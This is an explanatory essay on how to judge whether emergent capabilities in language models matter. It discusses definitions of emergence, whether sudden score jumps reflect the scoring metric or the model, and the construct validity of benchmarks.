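# Judging the significance of emergent capabilities in AI systems

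## What it means to say that an emergent capability matters

An emergent capability is an ability that, on the usual account, arose in an AI system without anyone building it in. For instance, developers train language models to predict text, but the finished models can also translate, write computer code and add numbers. Researchers disagree about which of these abilities matter, partly because they use "emergent" in several senses and an ability can matter in several ways. A standard for settling the disagreement would specify what evidence counts for and against the claim that a capability matters.

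### Language models and how researchers test them

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The philosopher Havlík (2025) explains in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that this function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers would collapse into a single layer and could not capture complicated patterns. The weights and a few similar adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that the neurons produce while the model processes a text are its internal activations, which change with every input.

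During training, the network receives text in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions are. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.9 for the right token gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a huge amount of text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

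Loss falls as developers add parameters, data and compute, following a power law over more than six orders of magnitude in the measurements that Havlík cites. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it gives little idea of which particular things a model can do. Researchers test those with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Performance on a single benchmark can be much harder to forecast than loss, and most of the argument about emergence began with that difficulty.

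### Four senses of "emergent"

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. One covers anything a model picks up from its training data, which they point out could simply be called "learned". If we set that use aside and include the older scientific literature, there are four senses that people argue about.

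An emergent capability most commonly means one that appears suddenly as models get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 to call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found this to be the most used definition in the academic literature. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 13 billion parameters scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect changes in the models' abilities or result from the scoring rules.

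Other researchers call an ability emergent when it arises without specific training. Their example is often few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Rogers and Luccioni identify two possible meanings of this definition. The first is only that the developers did not know they were training for the ability. A chatbot's plausible (and often illegal) chess moves would then qualify, even though the web is full of chess transcripts. The second is that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Anyone claiming this has to show it, but companies often keep their data secret, and even for open models Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for tracing an output to the evidence behind it. Newly written test questions do not solve the problem, since they may closely resemble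 old ones.

A third sense concerns what happens inside the system. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where successful performance comes with a new internal organisation that permits a shorter description of how the system works. They take physics as their model. An engineer can predict the flow of a liquid from bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking molecules. These quantities are coarse-grained, meaning that they summarise many small details, and once the engineer knows them, facts about individual molecules add nothing useful to the prediction. A possible case in AI is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers reported finding a compact representation of the board inside it. Krakauer and colleagues treat this case as promising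 but unproven.

"Emergent" can also describe a property that a whole has but its individual parts lack. In *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) treats this as the defining feature of emergence, giving the example that a single molecule of water is not wet. He adds that nobody has shown suddenness or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for this kind of novelty. Groups of AI agents may be an example, since Berti and colleagues report studies in which populations of interacting language models spontaneously settled on shared conventions.

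An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another. A half-written computer program may do nothing useful until the programmer adds the last control loop, and then work perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues use this case to show that a sudden gain in performance need not involve emergence in their sense. Nor does emergence in their sense have to be sudden, since a new organisation could form gradually. So a study that establishes either a sudden gain or a reorganisation leaves open whether the other occurred.

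### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers also distinguish kinds of emergence by how firmly the behaviour of the whole depends on the parts. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gives the standard account of the modest kind. It describes a system whose small parts change state according to a rule, the "microdynamic". A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, such as the system's starting state, but only by simulation. This means applying the rule repeatedly to see what happens, since no formula gives the answer sooner.

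Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each either alive or dead. At every tick, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell stays alive only if it has two or three. Some starting patterns are easy to work out by hand, such as the glider, a five-cell pattern that repeats its shape every four ticks, moving one square diagonally. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in every direction, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run the rule and watch. The definition does not depend on human ignorance, because even an ideal calculator, though faster than a person, would still have to go through the steps.

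Strong emergence is a much bolder idea. In the version that Bedau criticises, the whole has a causal power over its parts that does not come from the parts acting together. Bedau allows that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic", and notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers, about twenty-five years old, as evidence that any science had a use for it. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, instead calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Most of the dispute over that case concerns physicalism, the view that everything is fundamentally physical. According to Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, only weak emergence is compatible with physicalism.

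Claims about emergent AI capabilities require only weak emergence. Anyone with the hardware can calculate every output of a language model from its parameters, its input and any random numbers used to choose words. Chalmers lists neural networks among his examples of emergence in which the high-level behaviour is deducible, "perhaps with great difficulty". Whether a model is conscious is a separate question, and its ability to add or translate does not depend on the answer.

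Bedau and Chalmers mean slightly different things by "weak", however. For Chalmers, a weakly emergent phenomenon is one that is unexpected given the lower-level principles, which makes weak emergence partly a fact about the observer, whereas for Bedau it is a formal fact about which derivations exist. A report that an ability surprised the developers is therefore evidence of weak emergence only in Chalmers's sense. A better forecast may remove the surprise without changing the system.

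Havlík suggests that Bedau's definition of weak emergence may fit neural networks, because the only way to learn what abilities a network will acquire is to train it. That seems plausible, but it does little to identify the abilities that matter. A simple network that separates favourable film reviews from hostile ones might also qualify. Rogers and Luccioni make a similar complaint about the general philosophical notion of emergence, which applies to most deep learning models and so does not set the latest language models apart. Havlík also concludes that a mechanistic explanation of these abilities is not a satisfactory goal, since nobody could deduce them from a description of each neuron. This does not follow from weak emergence. Bedau observes that a step-by-step simulation can obscure a simpler explanation at the higher level, so such an explanation may exist, and researchers may be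 able to find it.

### Does the word explain anything?

The best-known criticism of the whole vocabulary of emergence is *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. Yudkowsky accepts the verb when a specific theory supports it, as when chemistry is said to emerge from interactions between atoms. He objects to using the noun as an explanation in itself, because saying only that intelligence "is an emergent phenomenon" provides no new prediction and no model. He adds that if emergence means high-level behaviour arising from many low-level elements, as it is usually defined, then everything larger than a quark is emergent. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", to see whether the sentence conveys any less.

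In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, the LessWrong writer DragonGod argues that calling a property emergent does rule something out. Someone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain predicts that single neurons are not conscious to any degree, and a conscious neuron would refute that claim. DragonGod compares the word to "recursive", which tells a programmer something about how an algorithm works but not enough to write it. But this use of "emergent" is too broad. A commenter pointed out that a brain has a mass of more than a kilogram and none of its neurons do. Chalmers had already made the same point about filing cabinets and decks of cards.

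A narrower definition is better because it makes claims of emergence falsifiable. Under this definition, a behaviour is emergent if a few coarse-grained variables inside the network predict it, and the individual weights add nothing to the prediction once those variables are known. Researchers may look for such variables and not find them, or find some and discover that altering them leaves the behaviour unchanged. This meets Yudkowsky's condition for using the verb, since it provides a definite model to judge on its merits. However, very few claims have met this standard. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues report that most of them remain untested for an internal mechanism of this kind. The word is therefore worth keeping as a name for a kind of organisation, but it cannot explain an ability whose mechanism nobody has looked for.

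### Three kinds of significance

Even a well-supported claim that a capability is emergent doesn't establish why the capability matters. A capability has scientific significance if it reveals a new kind of organisation in the system. It has cognitive significance if it shows that the system understands something, or that the system's internal states mean something. It has practical significance if it changes what people should build, rely on, guard against or regulate.

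A small network trained on a toy arithmetic problem can memorise its examples and then, long afterwards, begin to answer unseen cases correctly, an effect known as grokking. If inspection shows that the network has replaced its memorised answers with a general procedure, the finding has some scientific interest because it shows a learning system reorganising itself. It has almost no practical significance, since a pocket calculator does the same sums. Finding a procedure also doesn't settle whether the network understands arithmetic. Calculators contain efficient procedures too, and Krakauer and colleagues argue that calculators are not intelligent, because they cannot draw analogies between their procedures or adapt them to new uses.

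Proof-checking software goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Once a proof of an important theorem has passed, mathematicians can build on the theorem, and it is worth the same to them whether the proof came from a person with a deep idea, a neural network with a novel internal organisation or a program that searched blindly through billions of combinations. Krakauer and colleagues, who are sceptical about intelligence in language models, expect brute-force methods to be extremely useful on some problems. The source of a proof matters only when people want to know what else that source can do. A lucky search and a general method may produce the same proof but justify quite different expectations about the next theorem.

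An emergent capability can also have scientific significance without having cognitive significance. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys and humans learned pairs of arbitrary symbols that belonged to two different contexts. Through trial and error, both species could develop a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which context they were in. Humans could also develop that pattern within minutes after someone explained the task in words. The same internal organisation can therefore arise with or without verbal understanding, so finding it is not enough to show that such understanding is present.

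### The questions a standard has to settle

How much evidence a claim needs depends on the kind of significance it asserts. A regulator worried about misuse may need to know only how well a system performs and what that performance is being compared with, while a claim about understanding also requires evidence from inside the network. A standard that covers all three kinds of significance has to settle the following questions.

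1. What is the ability new relative to? The baseline might be smaller models, a forecast, existing tools or people, and an apparent jump may come from the scoring rule.
2. What is the test score evidence of? A test may fail to measure the ability it is named after, and results also depend on the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring the ability out.
3. Have the model's internal workings reorganised, so that a few coarse-grained variables now predict what it does?
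4. Does the internal structure do the work that researchers credit to it? To find out, they have to change the structure deliberately and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Does that structure represent anything, and if so, what?
6. What should developers, users or governments do differently, and at what level of ability should they be obliged to act?

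## Whether a jump in the score is a jump in the model

The debate about sudden emergence began with graphs of test scores against model size. On a typical graph, smaller models score close to zero, or no better than guessing, and scores rise steeply among the largest models. One explanation is that the large models have an ability that the small ones lack. Another is that ability improves steadily with model size, but the scoring rule gives no credit until the improvement is nearly complete.

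### The first reports of sudden gains

The standard example of a jump is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues reported that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. They saw no conflict between this and the smooth fall in loss, because a single skill can vary much more than a broad average, just as daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages.

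*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected similar cases from several families of models, using a definition of emergent ability that goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed near zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The score of LaMDA, a family of Google models, rose sharply only at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters scored no better than random guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion scored much higher.

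Flat scores across model sizes are weak evidence that a larger model will also fail. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell what a word means in different sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

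Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection to their graphs, that scoring only exact matches could make small, compounding improvements look like a sudden one. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought this was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where each answer is a single choice, so there is nothing to compound.

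### How an all-or-nothing score produces a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this suspicion into a general explanation. They begin with the smooth fall in loss as models grow. Suppose that a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Since loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right token, that probability is p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has k tokens, that the scorer gives credit only if all of them are right, and that errors are independent of each other. The chance of getting credit is then p^k, while the average number of wrong tokens is k(1 − p).

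For an answer of ten digits, with one token per digit, the two measures behave very differently.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

When a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it eliminates three of its five errors, but its score for complete answers only reaches 11 per cent. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 adds almost 80 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent, but the curves they get by assuming independence look much like the published ones.

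Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in another way. The usual rule gives one point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option, and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, a model could raise the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 and score nothing, then gain the whole point at 0.51. If many questions cross 0.5 at similar model sizes, the total score jumps. This answers Wei and colleagues' point about tasks with nothing to compound.

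Small tests and large gaps between model sizes make the jumps look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.1 per cent will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so it will seem completely unable to do the task. The GPT-3 addition results include no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the shape of the curve in that range is unknown.

### Testing the explanation

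Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on four GPT models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula p^k predicts.

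"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. It identified candidates for emergence by dividing the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. A line that is flat apart from one large step gets a high value. Of the 39 scoring rules in use, at most five produced any candidates. Exact match and the multiple-choice rule together accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand.

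That percentage would mean little if most of the tests used those two rules anyway. Rescoring the same outputs is stronger evidence, because only the rule changes. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped under the multiple-choice rule and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct values (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

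In a third set of experiments, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, a task in which they knew of no reported sudden abilities. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the curve resembled published examples of emergence. This proves that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced all the recorded jumps.

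Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few curves might look emergent by chance, because researchers have so many to look through. At least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models give roughly 88,000 curves, though the paper gives the figure as a million.

Schaeffer's public statements went further than the paper. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

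### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

If scoring rules caused every jump, continuous scores would remove them all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three large models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and measured their performance on twelve English and Chinese datasets at regular points during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on varying amounts of text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

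On eight of the datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were two general exams, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with continuous measures and found that the probability the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same threshold.

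The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not reflect any ability. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75^2 + 3 × 0.25^2 = 0.75 on every question. A model that always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each averages 1.02, which is worse, if the right answers are evenly spread over the options. This second model could improve its score from 1.02 to 0.75 by spreading its probabilities evenly, without learning anything about the questions. So a smooth Brier curve is weaker evidence against a jump than Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, although Du and colleagues do not show that this happened with LaMDA.

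Their own result also has limits. They did not apply continuous scores to the word problems, so the evidence that the threshold survives a change of metric comes from two multiple-choice exams. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four difficult datasets, so only the three large training runs show what happens below a loss of 2.2. Performance began to improve at a definite point, but it then rose gradually instead of jumping from inability to mastery.

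In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option relative to the others. Across 56 models, the jump on a set of questions in Persian disappeared, but those on MMLU and arithmetic remained. To find out why, they sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how badly the smaller models did on them. On the hardest questions, performance got worse as models grew and then got better. On the easiest, it improved, declined and improved again. The opposing trends roughly cancelled out, so overall performance stayed flat until both were rising.

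One hard question asks where the second law of thermodynamics says that heat doesn't flow from. The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the question without the negation, and so do worse before they do better. On this account the jump is real, since performance does start to rise faster at that point. But the models' answers were also changing during the flat stretch before it, which the total score doesn't show.

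### The part played by chance

Most graphs of performance against model size show one training run for each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks of various sizes, 200 times per size, changing only the random seed between runs. The seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly.

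The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average and the proportion of runs with an accuracy above 20 per cent rose more smoothly. A researcher with a single run per size could therefore have seen either a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds. Zhao and colleagues also increased the networks' depth and width separately. Successful runs first appeared abruptly in both series, at three layers when depth increased and at two attention heads per layer (their measure of width) when width increased. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so the size at which a typical run jumps can be larger than the minimum the task requires.

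The split did not depend on exact-match scoring. The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, a continuous measure on which a good score still requires every token to be right.

They then tested Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. Since training a large model many times is too expensive, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of existing models to random values and continued training on different mixtures of news articles and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the model with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10 per cent, some remained near zero while others reached at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above the guessing level. A model three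 times as large consistently reached that level with 10 per cent. The copies' losses on MMLU questions also split into groups, whereas the distribution of their losses on ordinary training text had a single peak.

These runs are less independent than the ones on addition, because all the copies shared most of their starting parameters. The ability is also modest, since the copies near zero had failed to produce answers in multiple-choice form, and much of the difference between the groups came from learning the format. Still, the experiments show a possibility that both sides of the debate had neglected. The difference between a model that succeeds and one that fails can be real and sharp, even though the probability of success increases gradually with size.

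### Hidden breaks within a training run

A smooth curve can also hide sudden changes. If a model learns many things abruptly but at different times, the average may still change gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such sudden changes in a network with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on each of 5,000 digits every 20 training steps and grouped digits whose loss had fallen in similar ways.

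This separated the digits by position (units, tens and so on) but did not pick out those that required carrying a 1 from the previous column, so the researchers divided the loss further. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for each parameter, and they selected up to 50 directions in which the loss curved most sharply. For each digit, they estimated how much of every change in loss came from movement in each direction. To do this, they multiplied the slope in that direction by the distance moved and added a correction for the curvature. In one of the resulting groups, 97 per cent of the digits needed a carry, compared with 51 per cent in the best group before.

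The overall loss had levelled off by step 1,000. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that no group had its main acceleration after that step when they grouped digits by ordinary loss, but 35.5 per cent of groups did when they divided the loss by direction. Tracking the loss on individual examples was therefore not enough to reveal the late changes. They also applied the method to a 40-million-parameter network trained on Wikipedia and found groups that matched grammatical constructions. Some of these groups also improved suddenly along one direction while their total loss fell smoothly.

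However, this definition of a break is fairly generous. A break is the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve has one, however small the acceleration. The figure of 35.5 per cent therefore shows when the groups changed fastest, but not that each of them made a large jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a different sign of abrupt change. It finds breaks at the same point in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a reorganisation of the network.

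*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) concludes that test scores cannot establish whether a model has gained a new capability, because some scores will miss one and others will jump without one. It recommends examining what has changed in the network's learned representations. That is good advice for claims of scientific significance, but too demanding for claims of practical significance.

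### When only a complete answer counts

A jump in the score may still matter even if the scoring rule fully explains it. Suppose a company uses a model to copy ten-digit account numbers from scanned invoices, and a payment arrives only if all ten digits are right. With a 0.9 chance of getting each digit right, the model would get about 65 of every 100 account numbers wrong. With a 0.99 chance, it would get about 10 wrong. The average number of wrong digits falls smoothly between these points, but the company has no use for an account number with nine correct digits, so exact match is the right measure here.

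Continuous scores also involve choices. Token edit distance treats a wrong digit in the thousands column the same as one in the units column, although the first error is a thousand times larger. Numerical error is a better measure for someone who wants a rough estimate. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and they knew of no research on whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds.

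Their explanation does undermine the use of a jump as evidence of something new inside the model. If steady improvement on each digit accounts for the whole curve, the curve gives no reason to suppose that the network has reorganised, and the jump's scientific significance has to rest on other evidence. Its practical significance is unaffected. Measuring the parts of a task separately can also give warning of a jump. Consider a harmful task with 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.8 will complete the task about 1 per cent of the time, and a tester who counts only complete successes may conclude that the model is far from dangerous. At 0.95 per step, it will succeed about 36 per cent of the time. Developers watching for such a task need to measure success on both the individual steps and the complete task.

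### What a standard has to fix

Researchers who claim that an ability appeared suddenly should name the metric they used and explain why they chose it. If the metric is all-or-nothing, they should also score the same outputs with a continuous metric and use enough questions to distinguish a low score from zero. Even then, the test may not measure the ability it is named after.

Anyone making the claim should also state what is increasing, because the same ability can appear in models of very different sizes. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion performed near chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better. Better training data may be one reason. A parameter threshold therefore applies only to a particular model family and training method. Du and colleagues propose using loss instead, and calling an ability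 emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This removes much of the variation due to model size and amount of training. But loss also depends on the training text and how developers divide it into tokens, so Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 does not carry over directly to models trained on other data.

One training run per model size can easily mislead. If half of all runs succeed at each of two sizes, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a one-in-four chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, even though size makes no difference. Nobody can train the largest models hundreds of times. A researcher with only one run can say that this model has the ability, but has much less basis for saying that models acquire it at this size.

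A result is surprising only relative to a forecast. Wei and colleagues call emergent abilities unpredictable by extrapolation from smaller models, but there are many ways to extrapolate. For example, suppose the lowest score in the GPT-3 addition results is 1 per cent, at 6 billion parameters. A straight line through the scores of 1 and 8 per cent, plotted against the logarithm of model size, forecasts about 32 per cent for the model with 175 billion. In the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues, accuracy is p^k and its negative logarithm is k(N/c)^α. Fitting that power law to the same two points gives a forecast of about 72 per cent. The actual score of 80 per cent is very surprising given the first forecast but only mildly surprising given the second. This is only an illustration, and it uses hindsight. The second forecast is also sensitive to the lowest score, and rises to 92 per cent if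 that score is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Wu and Lo made a more serious attempt to predict such a jump. They fitted separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, using only models below the point where scores took off, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. On three datasets, this predicted the rise better than the usual S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy. But they had located the take-off point by looking at the full results, and they chose the form of their curves to suit patterns they had already seen. A real test would apply the method to models that do not exist yet. A standard should therefore require researchers to publish their forecast, with its method and margin of error, before they test the larger model.

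## What a test score shows about a capability

Researchers could predict a model's score perfectly and still be wrong about what the model can do. A score records how the model did on particular questions under particular conditions. People usually want to claim something broader, such as that the model can reason mathematically. To infer this from the score, they have to assume that the questions require mathematical reasoning and that nothing else explains the result.

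### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with traits such as openness to experience, which nobody can measure directly. They call such a trait a construct, and a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the construct it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies this idea to language models. On this view, a mathematics benchmark is one imperfect indicator of mathematical ability, and its scores also reflect the wording of the questions, the format of the answers and mistakes made by the question writers.

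A test score can misrepresent a model's ability for many reasons. If the training data contained the test questions, a model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Companies may publish only their best results. Kearns also cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Such problems are common even in well-known tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 the research group Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge four others.

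Inferring ability from a test score is safer with people than with language models. We know from long experience how human abilities go together, so we can be almost certain that someone who solves olympiad problems can also work out a restaurant bill. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, so a test that works well for students may not support the same conclusions about a model.

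### What it is for a model to have a capability

In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin adapt an old analysis of human abilities, according to which a sleeping woman can still swim because she would swim if she tried. They propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried".

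A model can attempt a task without having wishes, but not every output is an attempt. A language model given a column of unsolved sums may continue the text with more unsolved sums, since worksheets often look like that. It has produced no right answers, but it hasn't attempted the sums either. Testers therefore have to get the model working on the task before they can count its failures as evidence of inability. They do this through elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort they use to bring out what a model can do. A success is easier to interpret than a failure, but a single success may be luck, so showing that a model can do a task reliably requires success over a range of cases.

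Anyone who believes a model has an ability can explain away every failure by saying that the model did not try, so testers need independent evidence that it tried, such as answers in the right format and correct solutions to easier versions of the problem under the same prompt. They also have to limit the help they give. A clearer instruction may reveal an ability the model already had, but ten thousand worked examples may teach it a new one, and a prompt that contains the method supplies part of the solution. A claim about a capability should therefore state how much help the model had and how often it succeeded.

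### Auditing the test

A model can also pass a test reliably without having the ability the test is named after, if there is an easier way to get the answers. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) sets out a four-step audit for finding such cases, ideally before anyone builds the benchmark. Three-digit addition can serve as an example.

1. State the claim as people actually make it. Here, the claim is that the model can add.
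2. Extract the assumptions about what the ability involves. Most people would assume that adding means following a procedure that works for any numbers, not remembering particular sums.
3. Derive what the system and its surroundings must be like if those assumptions hold. The model needs some way of carrying a 1 from one column to the next, whatever the digits are.
4. Check whether the test can tell the ability from a simpler substitute. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that had memorised them all would get full marks. Longer numbers would expose it.

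According to Kalaitzidis, a benchmark fails the fourth step if a system without the target mechanism can pass, or if the benchmark cannot uniquely identify a system that has it. The paper names five ways a benchmark can fail, three of which arise because different mechanisms can produce the same output. In "proxy substitution", a system succeeds by exploiting statistical regularities in the test. In "criterion leakage", a system matches a human figure, such as learning speed, and people infer that it learns as humans do. In "architectural indistinguishability", a system's design rules out the mechanism, but this does not show in its scores.

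The remaining two arise because the test covers too narrow a range of conditions. "Context blindness" means the test never varies the setting, so it cannot distinguish general competence from skill at one kind of task. An "approximation ceiling" occurs when two systems would behave differently only in conditions the benchmark does not test.

Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. Their design combines a part that learns by observing, a part that learns by acting and a controller that switches between them. They would measure how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. But they also draw on cybernetics, the study of feedback, in which learning means correcting errors in real time as the environment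 responds. A system trained on stored experience might need just as few attempts, so counting attempts cannot show that a system learns from real-time feedback. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback while the system learns and measuring whether its learning changes.

That criticism depends heavily on the second step. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that they want machines that learn quickly by any means, and that the number of attempts measures this directly. The audit would then give little basis for objection. Kalaitzidis accepts that the procedure assumes claims about mechanisms, which makes it most useful for claims of scientific or cognitive significance. For a practical claim, the fourth step is still worth taking in a weaker form. A company buying a model to add invoices does not care how the model adds, but it needs to know whether the model will fail on invoices unlike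 those in the test.

Kalaitzidis also says the framework should be rejected if its criteria fail to distinguish systems that have the target mechanism from those that only imitate the performance, or if they do so no better than standard benchmarks. To refute it by experiment, critics would have to show that standard benchmarks predict the relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as audited ones. This condition is fair, but Kalaitzidis does not make the comparison, so the claim that audited benchmarks predict better is still a hypothesis.

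### Comparing many scores at once

Kearns approaches construct validity statistically. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more closely with each other than with scores on, say, a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. Without discriminant validity, there is no reason to attribute the scores to mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

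The usual way to look for such patterns is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, and f is a shorter list of underlying abilities that nobody observes directly. The table L gives the weight of each ability in each test, and e is the error specific to each test. A computer estimates f, L and e from the scores of many models. Larger language models do better at almost everything, so an apparent general ability may mostly reflect size. Kearns's version lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and allows scores to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the score expected from guessing.

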